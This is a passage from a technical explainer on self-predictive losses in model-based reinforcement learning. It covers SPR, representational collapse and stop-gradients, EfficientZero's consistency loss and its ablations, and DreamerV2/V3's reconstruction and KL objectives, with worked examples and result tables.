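Predicting further ahead also helped. The mean was barely above the control's without any dynamics, but it rose with one predicted step and again with five. Beyond about five steps, performance kept improving in only some games.

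The medians are harder to interpret, since the one-step and no-dynamics versions both fell below the control. Schwarzer and colleagues consider the median unreliable because a few games determine it. They also rescaled the scores against those of DQN, an older agent, after 50 million training steps. On that scale, the median was 0.278 for the control, 0.295 without dynamics, 0.346 with one step and 0.361 with five. The games Boxing and Up N Down contribute 0.21 of SPR's mean of 0.704.

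Self-prediction did not solve exploration. In Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find, SPR scored 124 points against the human reference of 69,571.

Even with the extra loss, SPR needed far less computing time than SimPLe, the agent that predicts whole frames. Training and evaluating SPR on one game took 4.6 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 2.1 hours for the control and about 500 for SimPLe.

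### A perfect score for an empty encoding

The version with the squared error played only slightly better than random. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to representational collapse, in which different observations receive the same or nearly the same latent state.

Suppose the encoder gives every screen the same non-zero vector. The dynamics function then only has to output that vector again, whatever the action. Each of the five cosines is 1, so the loss is −5, the lowest possible value, even though the encoding contains no information about the game. Suppose instead that a useful encoder tells screens apart, but the predictions get worse further ahead, with cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The loss is then −4.25, so the useless encoder scores better on this loss alone.

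Giving the model the agent's actions does not remove the problem. If all encodings are the same constant, a predictor that always outputs that constant makes no errors, as *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out for action-conditioned predictors in general.

Collapse had already occurred in an earlier system. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained an encoder $\phi$ and a latent model to predict the next reward and the next latent state. They proved that such a model cannot confuse states with different values if both predictions are perfect. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$, under certain smoothness conditions,

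$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)|\le K\,\lVert\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_2)\rVert+\frac{2\,(L_R+\gamma K L_P)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the largest errors in predicting rewards and latent states, and $K$ limits how quickly values can change across the latent space. If two states share a latent state, the first term is zero. If there are also no prediction errors, the second term is zero and the states must have equal values. But at $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of only 0.01 allows two states that share a latent state to differ in value by 2.

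The proof also does not show that training will reach such a solution. In a toy world where the agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a ring, the encoder's output first collapsed to nearly zero. This made the next latent state trivial to predict but left a large reward error. After a few thousand updates, the collapse ended and the encoder represented the agent's position. When Gelada and colleagues used four identical rings, the encoder captured almost nothing about which one the agent was on, since this made no difference to rewards.

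Gelada and colleagues trained an encoder on Atari using only the reward and latent-state losses, and let a Q-learning agent use the result without changing the encoder. The latent states collapsed to zero. Larger batches, which contain more varied rewards, did not prevent this. Adding a reconstruction loss did, because a decoder cannot recover different screens from one constant vector. Even then, the agent performed only as well as one that used a random, untrained encoder.

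The same losses worked much better when added to ordinary Q-learning, with the Q-learning loss also training the encoder. Without any reconstruction, this agent beat its baseline in 44 of 60 Atari games, lost in 14 and tied in two. In a further comparison, predicting the next latent state helped more than reconstructing the current screen or predicting the next screen. Training the predicted latent state to give the right action values, which is closer to what MuZero does, tended to make the agent worse.

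### What keeps the encodings apart

The reward-based loss is one of SPR's several safeguards. If the encoder maps every screen to the same vector, every screen also gets the same action values, which Q-learning penalises once rewards differ. As in the corridor, there is no such penalty until the agent finds its first reward. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that Q-learning explains why SPR works with $\tau=0$. BYOL, the image-recognition method that inspired SPR's design, has no reward loss and learns very poor representations at that setting.

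The cosine is another safeguard because it ignores the vectors' length, so the agent can't reduce the loss by shrinking them all towards zero, as it could with a squared error. The vectors can still all end up pointing the same way.

The stop-gradient blocks a more direct route to collapse. Without it, training can reduce the error by making the targets easier to predict, as well as by improving the predictions. Removing the stop-gradient lowered SPR's mean score from 0.704 to 0.515.

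The corridor's alternating lamp shows how this works. Let the encoder give red the number $a=1$ and green the number $b=-0.5$, and let the predictor multiply the current number by $p$. The total squared error is

$$(pa-b)^2+(pb-a)^2$$

and the best predictor is $p=-0.8$. It predicts −0.8 for green, where the target is −0.5, and 0.4 for red, where the target is 1. Now take one small training step on the two encodings, with a step size of 0.01:

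- With the stop-gradient, they become 0.9952 and −0.5096. The sum of their squares stays at 1.250.
- Without it, they become 0.9832 and −0.5156. The sum of their squares falls to 1.233.

If the steps are small enough and the predictor stays optimal, the version with the stop-gradient ends near 0.79 and −0.79. This encoding separates the two colours and predicts each change perfectly. Without the stop-gradient, the numbers keep shrinking as long as any error remains.

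Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Let $\Phi$ be a table with one row per state and one column per feature. If the predictor is always optimal, the update steps are infinitely small, and the targets have a stop-gradient, then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes, so the columns keep their lengths and the angles between them. An optimal predictor has already removed every error that rescaling or mixing the existing features could remove, so the encoder's updates can only rotate the columns.

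This guarantee covers the columns, so with a single feature the rows can still become identical, which is collapse in the everyday sense. If the lamp's encodings had started at 1 and 0.5, both would have ended at 0.79. The column would have kept its length, but the encodings would no longer have distinguished the lamp's colours. With two or more independent columns, the rows cannot all become identical.

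Real training breaks the theorem's conditions. In 100 random environments with 20 states each, Tang and colleagues found that the columns began to align when they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Larger training steps also caused partial collapse. This may explain why SPR failed with a squared error, even though the theorem covers that loss. SPR's predictor is a neural network that is never quite optimal, and its training steps are finite in size. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation. DeepMDP's squared loss worked alongside Q-learning, but with 500 times as many environment steps, so the encoder had far more reward data to learn from.

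SPR depends less on the moving average than its design suggests. Schwarzer and colleagues tried nine values of $\tau$ between 0 and 0.999 on ten games, and SPR never failed to train. With augmentation, $\tau=0$, which removes the averaging, was clearly best. They suggest that augmentation already provides the stability of a slowly updated target, and that such a target delays learning when data is scarce.

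Removing the projection and prediction heads did more harm, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to collapse. SPR's projection head is also the first layer of its Q-learning head. Without it, the self-prediction loss trains only the convolutional layers, which hold about 80,000 of the network's three to four million weights.

Contrastive losses instead avoid collapse by pushing the encodings of different observations apart. Schwarzer and colleagues tested four contrastive losses in their agent. None clearly improved on the augmented Rainbow control, which suggests that keeping encodings apart is not enough to make them useful. The best mean score was 0.506 and the best median was 0.231.

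*R2R2* (2026) still describes the stop-gradient as critical for stable training. *VPFlow* (2026) lists target encoders, stop-gradients and explicit regularisers as the usual protections, but replaces them with value targets for the predicted latent states, an approach closer to MuZero's.

### Which features training recovers

An encoder that avoids collapse still has to leave out most information. Tang and colleagues worked out what it keeps in a simplified setting with no rewards, a fixed policy, and a linear encoder and predictor. They also assumed that all states are equally common, that the features start at right angles to each other, each with length 1, and that a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse.

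Under these assumptions, training favours the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix. An eigenvector here is a pattern of numbers over the states that one step of the environment multiplies, on average, by a constant called the eigenvalue. Take the pattern that gives red +1 and green −1:

| Lamp | Expected number one step after red | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates at every step | −1 | −1 |
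| Keeps its colour with probability 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Takes a random colour at every step | 0 | 0 |

The best encoding with $k$ features contains the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. These are the aspects of the present that best predict the future. The alternating lamp ranks near the top even if it has no effect on rewards, while the random lamp ranks at the bottom even though it is just as visible. One feature is always wasted on the eigenvector that gives every state the same number, because its eigenvalue is 1.

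Predicting several steps ahead makes the ranking sharper. Over five steps, eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.33 and 0.03, so a feature that fades quickly almost disappears. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) makes the related argument that adding up predictions over many future steps separates the eigenvalues and gives a clearer learning signal. The sharper ranking might partly explain why five steps worked better than one in SPR.

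The theory shows only that a measure of how much the features capture about the transitions never falls during training, not that training finds the best encoding. In an example with two states and one feature, an encoder that starts near the lower-ranked eigenvector never reaches the higher-ranked one. The symmetry assumption is also strong, since a broken brick in Breakout does not come back. In random environments without symmetry, Tang and colleagues still saw large but unsteady improvements. They also built a three-state environment in which training made almost no progress. Adding a second encoder that predicts backwards in time fixed that case, but on 30 tasks in a 3D world it performed about as well as forward prediction alone.

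SPR's predictions depend on the agent's actions, which this analysis mostly leaves out. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each action its own predictor. They kept the earlier assumptions and added that the agent chooses all actions equally often, that the transitions are symmetric for each action, and that all actions share the same eigenvectors. If $\lambda_a$ is the eigenvalue of a feature under action $a$, training now ranks features by the average of $\lambda_a^2$, which splits into two parts:

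$$\operatorname{mean}_a(\lambda_a^2)=\left(\operatorname{mean}_a\lambda_a\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}_a(\lambda_a)$$

The first part is the ranking that a predictor without access to the actions would use. The second part favors features that respond differently to different actions.

Suppose the agent can press a switch, which changes the lamp's colour, or wait, which doesn't. The eigenvalues are −1 for pressing and 1 for waiting. Their mean is 0, so a predictor that isn't given the action treats the lamp as noise. The mean of their squares is 1, so a predictor that is given the action ranks the lamp highest. Conditioning on actions therefore adds features the agent controls to those that are predictable anyway.

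Khetarpal and colleagues found some support for this in practice. Used as an extra loss, the action-conditioned version did better than the version without actions in three of four small grid-world tasks and equally well in the fourth. It also did better in two of three classic control tasks and equally well in the third. A loss that kept only the variance part did badly in all four grid worlds, so features that distinguish between actions are not enough by themselves. With neural networks, however, that loss also works against the predictor that ignores actions, which could explain some of the failure.

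In this simplified setting, learning the features amounts to finding the best compressed approximation of each action's transition matrix. The agent therefore gets a small model of its environment as well as a better encoder. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* that, under different but still strong assumptions, an agent can estimate a self-predictive model and then learn efficiently in its latent space.

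### The question SPR left open

SPR's scores cannot show whether its model would be useful for planning. A badly predicted latent state gives SPR's encoder a poorer training signal, but no action depends directly on the prediction. In MuZero, the search would evaluate that latent state and might choose a move because of it. The same loss could therefore help MuZero through both a better encoder and more accurate predictions during the search. It could also use up capacity on predictable details unrelated to rewards, a problem MuZero was designed to avoid.

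Schwarzer and colleagues did not settle whether a model like MuZero's could work with little data, or whether a self-prediction loss would help. The EfficientZero paper later tested both questions.

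## What did EfficientZero add to MuZero, and how much did it matter?

On Atari 100k, which allows only two hours of play per game, MuZero scores lower than SPR, even though MuZero plans ahead and SPR doesn't. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran MuZero Reanalyze on this benchmark in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Its mean human-normalised score was 0.562 and its median 0.227, compared with 0.704 and 0.415 for SPR. They then made three changes and named the result EfficientZero, which had a mean of about 1.9 and a median of about 1.1. It was the first agent to beat the human reference on both measures after so little play. DQN has a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on the same games, but after 500 times as much play.

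### What goes wrong with little data

Each change addresses a problem that Ye and colleagues saw in MuZero when data is scarce. The main problem is that the model gets too little supervision, because rewards are often sparse and value targets are noisy. The search uses the model to produce the policy targets, so the model's errors can also end up in the training data.

The EfficientZero paper also found that reward predictions stayed inaccurate even with enough data, and that these errors add up as the search looks further ahead. Finally, the value targets go out of date, because many of the rewards in old games reflect what an earlier, weaker policy did. EfficientZero trains for 120,000 steps on batches of 256 positions but collects only 100,000 positions, so it uses each one about 300 times on average.

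### The consistency loss

Once the next screen arrives, the agent has two latent states for the same moment. The dynamics function predicted one, and the encoder computes the other from the screen. The consistency loss trains the prediction to match the encoding.

Starting from the encoding $s_t$ of the current observation, the dynamics function predicts $\hat s_{t+1}$, which has to match $s_{t+1}$, the encoding of the next observation. As in SPR, a projector, $P_1$, compresses both latent states, here from 2,304 numbers to 1,024, and a second small network, $P_2$, transforms only the predicted vector. The loss averages over five predicted steps:

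$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}=-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(\hat s_{t+k})\big),\;\operatorname{sg}\big[P_1(s_{t+k})\big]\Big)$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes the encoding a fixed target. Ye and colleagues chose this direction because the encoding comes from the actual screen and is probably more accurate than the dynamics function's prediction. The loss still trains the encoder, because the training signal passes back through the dynamics function to $s_t$. The total loss weights consistency at 2, reward and policy at 1 each, and value at 0.25.

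In the corridor with the lamp, this loss can train the model before the agent finds a reward. If the encoder encodes both the cell and the lamp, the latent state the model predicts for moving right from A when the lamp is red must match the encoding of B when the lamp is green. An encoder that gives every cell the same latent state would also satisfy the loss. EfficientZero uses much the same safeguards against this collapse as SPR.

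A perfect score doesn't require the two latent states to be equal, because the projector can drop some of their content and $P_2$ can reshape what remains. A few months earlier, de Vries and colleagues had proposed a stricter penalty, the squared distance between the latent states themselves. According to Ye and colleagues, that penalty had mixed effects on performance in two environments with simple, low-dimensional observations.

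EfficientZero's self-prediction loss is nearly the same as SPR's. EfficientZero follows the image-recognition method SimSiam in using the current encoder for both branches, as SPR did in its best Atari runs. The important difference is that EfficientZero's search evaluates the predicted latent states to choose moves, whereas SPR never plans with them.

### Two changes to rewards and values

EfficientZero also replaces MuZero's step-by-step reward predictions with a value prefix, the discounted sum of the rewards over the next few steps. In Ye and colleagues' Pong example, the paddle stays still while the ball flies past. It's hard to predict the exact step on which the agent will lose the point, but easy to predict that it will lose it soon. The search needs only the sum, and with EfficientZero's discount of about 0.988 per step, losing the point one step later hardly changes it.

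A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the predicted latent states in order and outputs the sum of the rewards so far. To test this approach, Ye and colleagues collected 100,000 steps of Pong with a half-trained agent, then fitted one model to predict individual rewards and another to predict their sum, using part of the data. The model that predicted individual rewards overfitted, with a lower error on the training data but a much higher error on the rest when predicting five steps ahead.

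The off-policy correction changes how EfficientZero computes value targets from old games. It uses fewer recorded rewards the older the game is, then estimates the value of the state that follows them by running a new search with the current networks.

For example, suppose an old policy in the corridor stood still in A for three steps and then walked to C. With five recorded rewards, the value target for A is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The current policy walks straight to C, so the correct value is 0.9. If the agent keeps only the first recorded reward and then uses the correct value of 0.9 for A from a new search, the target becomes $0+0.9\times0.9=0.81$. In the game Up N Down, the correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569. It also doubles the computation needed to refresh old games.

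### How much each change contributed

Ye and colleagues removed one change at a time and trained the agent again on all 26 games.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| **EfficientZero** | **1.943** | **1.090** |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |

The paper reports a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160 for EfficientZero, though the totals in its main results and running text differ slightly. Its successor, *EfficientZero V2*, later reached a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286.

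Removing the consistency loss lowered the mean by 1.06, more than twice as much as removing either of the other changes. It also lowered the median most, by 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the value prefix and 0.25 for the off-policy correction.

The three drops add up to 1.99, but EfficientZero's mean is only 1.38 higher than MuZero's, so the changes must reinforce one another. Without the consistency loss, the value prefix and the correction together raised MuZero's mean by only 0.32, whereas removing either one when the loss was present lowered the mean by about 0.46. This is probably because both depend on the model, since the value prefix is computed from predicted latent states and the correction runs a new search. Ye and colleagues didn't test MuZero with only the consistency loss added, so their results don't show its effect alone.

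The consistency loss helped in most games, but by uneven amounts. Without it, the agent scored worse in 21 games, slightly better in four, and the same in Freeway. Breakout, Boxing, Demon Attack and Asterix account for about 60% of the drop in the mean score. The median also dropped sharply, so the effect was not limited to those four games.

Individual scores varied a lot between runs. EfficientZero's three runs of Asterix ended at about 15,000, 18,000 and 43,000 points. For the version without the consistency loss, the paper lists 237 points in Breakout in one table and 12 in another. Differences in single games are therefore unreliable, but this variation is unlikely to explain a drop of more than half in the mean.

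The consistency loss uses the same kind of augmentation as SPR, which could have produced part of the gain. Ye and colleagues checked this on eight games. The mean normalised score was 3.03 for the full agent, 2.90 without augmentation and 0.61 without the consistency loss. Breakout dominates these averages, but the agent without augmentation also beat the agent without the loss in all eight games. Augmentation therefore explains little of the benefit, although it mattered more in SPR.

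Ye and colleagues found that, with more data, the consistency loss still sped up training considerably, the value prefix helped mainly early on, and the off-policy correction was no longer necessary.

### Recovering the screen from a predicted state

To find out why the agent did so badly without the consistency loss, Ye and colleagues froze the weights of two trained agents, one trained with the loss and one without it, and trained a decoder for each to turn its latent states back into images. Both decoders recovered the current screen well from the encoder's latent state, but only the decoder for the agent trained with the loss recovered the basic picture from the latent states that the dynamics function predicted.

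Because the agents' weights were frozen, the decoder couldn't add information to the latent states. So the states predicted with the consistency loss contain at least the rough layout of future screens, which is more than value equivalence requires. The published evidence consists of example images with no error measure, so it doesn't show how much fine detail survives.

Even without the consistency loss, the encoder kept enough information to redraw the screen, so MuZero-style training evidently doesn't remove everything irrelevant to rewards.

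The decoder's failure on predicted states is harder to interpret. Those states may lack the information, or they may hold it in a form that the decoder can't decode. Suppose the encoder represents red as 1 and green as 0, while the dynamics function does the reverse. A decoder trained only on the encoder's states would get the colour wrong in every predicted state, even though the information is there. The drift that de Vries and colleagues observed in MuZero makes such a mismatch plausible.

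Ye and colleagues call the problem a "distributional shift" between the two kinds of latent state, which fits either explanation. They don't specify which kind the decoder in their test was trained on. Training a new decoder only on predicted states from the agent without the consistency loss would help separate the explanations. If that decoder recovered the screens, the loss would mainly have aligned the two kinds of state rather than added information.

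The test also doesn't show that the search uses the recovered detail. The agent with clearer predictions played better, but the same loss could have caused both. In a later experiment on Breakout, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero agents together with a decoder, using four different weights for the decoder's loss. Adding a consistency loss made the decoded images markedly clearer, but the average score rose only from 350 to 371, and they saw no clear trend in performance. In Go, the consistency loss had a negligible effect on the images and no clear effect on playing strength. But the decoder's loss also trained these agents, so it may already have provided some of the benefit of a consistency loss.

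### Where the loss helps and where it doesn't

*LightZero* (Niu, Pu and colleagues, 2023), a software library and benchmark covering nine algorithms of the AlphaZero and MuZero family, provides the comparison missing from the EfficientZero paper. On six Atari games, adding only the consistency loss to MuZero improved performance in five and made little difference in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding the value prefix as well helped further in only two of the six. Niu and colleagues left the off-policy correction out of their main experiments because it took a lot of time and brought little benefit.

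In a maze with sparse rewards, MuZero with the consistency loss came close to the best possible score, while plain MuZero made no significant progress. This fits the diagnosis that MuZero lacks supervision when rewards are rare. But the agent with both the consistency loss and the value prefix also failed, so predicting the value prefix may have interfered with learning.

They also tested the consistency loss on three kinds of observation. The table lists the cosine similarity between predicted and encoded latent states, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

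| Environment | Observation | Cosine at the start | Cosine after 800,000 steps | Effect of the loss on play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Screen image | 0.875 | 0.987 | Large improvement |
| Lunar Lander | A few physical measurements | 0.913 | 0.974 | Small improvement |
| TicTacToe | Board | 0.782 | 0.662 | Slower early learning with one optimiser |

In TicTacToe, predictions and encodings moved further apart during training. The slowdown appeared when Niu and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, a basic method for updating a network's weights. They conjecture that the loss interferes with the rest of training because successive boards differ in only one square. One small game can't establish that the loss hurts in board games generally, but the result does show that more supervision for the model doesn't always help.

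A reconstruction loss is an alternative to the consistency loss. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more faithful to the environment but had little effect on its performance. Popovici compared the two losses directly in a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (2025). Popovici added each loss separately to MuZero Reanalyze, with a weight of 2 and no augmentation, and trained the agents on about 100,000 steps per game. The table gives mean scores with 95% confidence intervals.

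| Game | Runs per agent | MuZero | With consistency loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) | 8.4 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| Breakout | 5 | 65.8 (43.4 to 101.4) | 87.6 (70.5 to 104.7) | 44.6 (35.4 to 53.9) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5 | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 649 (547 to 766) | 644 (549 to 741) |

The consistency loss had a higher average than plain MuZero in Pong and Breakout, but their intervals overlap. The intervals are separate only in Ms. Pac-Man, where both losses made the agent worse. The two losses differ most clearly in Breakout, where every run with the consistency loss beat every run with the reconstruction loss.

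Popovici suggests that reconstruction is the harder task when data is scarce. In Pong, the decoder first learned to draw the score and the boundary lines. The ball and paddles became clearer only later and still had visible errors. The poor results in Ms. Pac-Man might have a similar cause, since the agent has to predict several ghosts moving through a maze.

The weight of the consistency loss also seemed to matter. In Pong, the average score was 12.1 at a weight of 2, 3.7 at 4 and 11.7 at 8. Popovici concludes that the losses need careful tuning for each game, but scores at a weight of 4 ranged from −20 to 19 across ten runs, so much of the difference between weights could be chance.

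Popovici's plain MuZero averaged 7.4 points in Pong, whereas Ye and colleagues reported −6.7 for theirs. The networks were mostly the same, but the implementations differed in details such as the optimiser and how they normalised signals inside the network. The 14-point gap between the baselines is about three times the improvement Popovici measured from the consistency loss.

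## Why does Dreamer reconstruct its observations, and can it stop?

Dreamer descends from PlaNet, a 2018 agent that planned inside a learned model of images, rather than from MuZero, which came a year later. PlaNet trained its model by reconstructing images, and Dreamer kept that loss. EfficientZero, by contrast, added its consistency loss to fix a model that had learned too little from rewards.

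The first Dreamer, in 2019, replaced PlaNet's planner with a policy network that learns inside the model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, the first agent to reach human-level Atari scores by learning its behaviour entirely inside a separately trained world model. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. With 200 million frames per Atari game, its median score was 830% of the human reference, against 693% for MuZero by the same measure. On Atari 100k, its mean score was 125% and its median 49%, well below EfficientZero's. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds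 in Minecraft from scratch without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that Dreamer 4 learned to collect them from recorded play alone.

### A model built to explain images

The world model in every version is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state has two parts: a memory $h_t$, which it computes deterministically, and $z_t$, which it samples from a probability distribution. One step runs as follows:

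1. A sequence model updates the memory from the previous latent state and action, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
2. A dynamics predictor gives a distribution $p(z_t\mid h_t)$ without access to the new observation $x_t$.
3. The encoder gives its own distribution, $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$, with access to the observation.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, two small networks predict the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$, and a decoder reconstructs $x_t$.

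The first two steps do the job of MuZero's dynamics function, but they can also represent chance. DreamerV2 builds $z_t$ from 32 variables with 32 possible values each. If the corridor's lamp turned red or green at random at every time step, the predictor could give each colour a probability of one half, while MuZero's dynamics function would have to output a single latent state.

The reconstruction loss comes from a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables. A good model makes the recorded images probable. That probability is hard to compute, so training lowers an upper bound on its negative logarithm instead. For a single image, leaving out history and actions, the bound is

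$$-\ln p(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\ln p(x\mid z)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the reconstruction loss, which encourages a detailed latent state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the one the model predicts without the image. It is 0 when the two match, so it encourages latent states that the model could have predicted anyway. Without the reconstruction loss, an encoder could bring the divergence to 0 by recording nothing.

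DreamerV3 splits the divergence into two losses and weights the three resulting losses at 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\left(1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[\operatorname{sg}(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\right]\right)$$

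$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,\operatorname{sg}(p(z_t\mid h_t))\right]\right)$$

The prediction loss trains the model to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's. The representation loss moves the encoder's output towards the predictor's, so that it becomes easier to predict. This last loss has a small weight because a poorly trained predictor would make the encoder's representations worse.

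Dreamer's dynamics loss is a kind of self-prediction loss, as Hauri and Zenke (2026) observe in *Dreamer-CDP*. It trains the model to predict its own encoding of the next observation, with a stop-gradient on the target. So Dreamer has always had both self-prediction and reconstruction losses, and reconstruction also helps prevent the self-prediction from collapsing.

Taking the maximum with 1 in the last two losses is called free bits. Once a divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), its loss stays at 1 and stops training the network. Training then no longer pushes the latent state to become more predictable by losing information, and concentrates on the prediction loss.

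In the random lamp example, if the encoder records the colour with certainty and the predictor gives each colour a probability of one half, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. That is under the limit, so nothing pushes the encoder to discard the colour. With two independent random lamps, the divergence is 1.39 nats, which is over the limit, so the representation loss weakly pushes the encoder to discard some of the colour information.

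Free bits also made it workable to use a single set of loss weights across domains. DreamerV2 weighted the divergence at 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control. 3D scenes contain much detail that the agent can ignore, so earlier models needed a high weight there to simplify their latent states, but in a game the same weight could make them lose a few important pixels.

### An actor that lives on latent states

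Dreamer's actor network picks an action directly from the current latent state, without searching first, and a critic network estimates values. Both networks learn from imagined play. The agent encodes a stretch of recorded experience into latent states, and the model predicts about 15 steps forward from them, using actions sampled from the actor. It generates no images during these steps. The reward predictor estimates the reward at each step, and the critic estimates the rewards after the last one. Over 200 million frames of an Atari game, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined latent states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

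The actor therefore learns in a world that lacks anything the latent state omits. Suppose the corridor gives its reward only if the lamp is green when the agent enters C. If the latent state omits the lamp and both colours are equally common, the best reward prediction for entering C is 0.5. The actor gets the same input whether the lamp is red or green, so it cannot learn to wait a step for green. More imagined practice does not help, and neither does real play, because the actor gets the same incomplete latent states there.

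MuZero trains its encoder on errors in the value and policy predictions, so the encoder can learn to keep details that improve those predictions. DreamerV2 holds its world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors can't change what the latent state contains. The world model learns only from its losses on images, rewards and episode endings, and from the KL divergence.

DreamerV3's critic also learns from recorded play, through a loss with a weight of 0.3 that Hafner and colleagues added to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. This replay value loss appears to train the model as well as the critic. In their ablation, Hafner and colleagues count value predictions among the signals that shape the latent state. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), who reimplemented DreamerV3 in *R2-Dreamer*, list the value objective among those that supervise its encoder.

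### Blocking one signal at a time

To find out which signals matter, Hafner and colleagues kept all of DreamerV2's predictions but blocked one prediction's gradient, or training signal, from reaching the latent state. With image gradients blocked, the decoder still learns to reconstruct images, but only from what the other losses have put into the latent state. They trained each version on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames and counted scores within 5% of each other as ties. The table also includes two of their other ablations.

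| DreamerV2 version | Median score | Games better | Games worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full agent** | **1.64** | | | |
| Reward gradients blocked | 1.68 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Continuous instead of discrete $z_t$ | 1.08 | 8 | 42 | 5 |
| Encoder and predictor moved towards each other equally fast | 0.84 | 6 | 44 | 5 |
| Image gradients blocked | 0.04 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

DreamerV2 barely learned to play without image gradients, but removing reward gradients did not lower its median score. The mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games in which the human tester scored badly dominate that mean, and removing layer normalisation, a routine network component, lowered it just as much without hurting the median. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a representation not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. This might explain why 15 games improved without reward gradients,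 though the ablation does not test it.

DreamerV2 normally moves the predictor towards the encoder four times as fast as it moves the encoder towards the predictor. Making the two speeds equal halved the median score. DreamerV3 uses unequal loss weights for the same purpose. Reconstructing images was therefore not enough for good performance, and the agent also had to predict its own latent states accurately. This is unsurprising, because the actor learns almost entirely from those predictions.

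The figure of 0.04 is strong evidence against learning a latent state from immediate rewards alone, but MuZero also learns its state from values. With the image gradients blocked, DreamerV2's model still learned from rewards, episode endings and the divergence, but not from values, because the critic never trains the model. In the original corridor, arriving in A and arriving in B both earn 0, so predicting rewards doesn't directly train the encoder to distinguish the two cells, whereas predicting their values, 0.9 and 1, would.

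DreamerV3's ablation is closer to MuZero's case. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradients or both the reward and value gradients. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some of the tasks. This time the agent without reconstruction gradients still had a value signal, but it did much worse than the full agent. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without an overall score to compare with DreamerV2's. The results support the paper's suggestion that later agents could pretrain on data without rewards.

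### The case against pixels

A reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, regardless of its importance to the game. DreamerV2 shrinks the Atari screen to 64 × 64 grey pixels, and its loss for each pixel is half the squared error, plus a constant. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving a white one-pixel ball out of a black screen adds 0.5 to the loss. An error of 0.02 in every pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice, adds $4{,}096\times\tfrac12\times0.02^2$, or about 0.82, so correcting the background reduces the loss more than drawing the ball does.

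Hafner and colleagues suspected this in Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. It was the one game where DreamerV2 clearly fell behind its model-free rivals. DreamerV3 still reconstructs pixels, yet it scored about 941,000 in Video Pinball, above the 775,000 listed for MuZero, so a model that uses reconstruction can evidently do well despite the tiny ball. DreamerV3 is also bigger and has many other changes, so we can't tell from the scores which of them helped.

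The problem appears outside Atari too. In *Dreaming V2*, Okada and Taniguchi (2022) show DreamerV2's reconstructions of robot-arm scenes with objects missing, an effect they call object vanishing. To test for it, Morihira and colleagues took five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots and simple mechanical systems, and shrank the objects that matter: a ball to a twelfth of its size, a pole to a twentieth of its width, and a target to a third of its size. Their agent without a decoder beat DreamerV3 by a wide margin on these tasks, though they designed the benchmark to expose this weakness.

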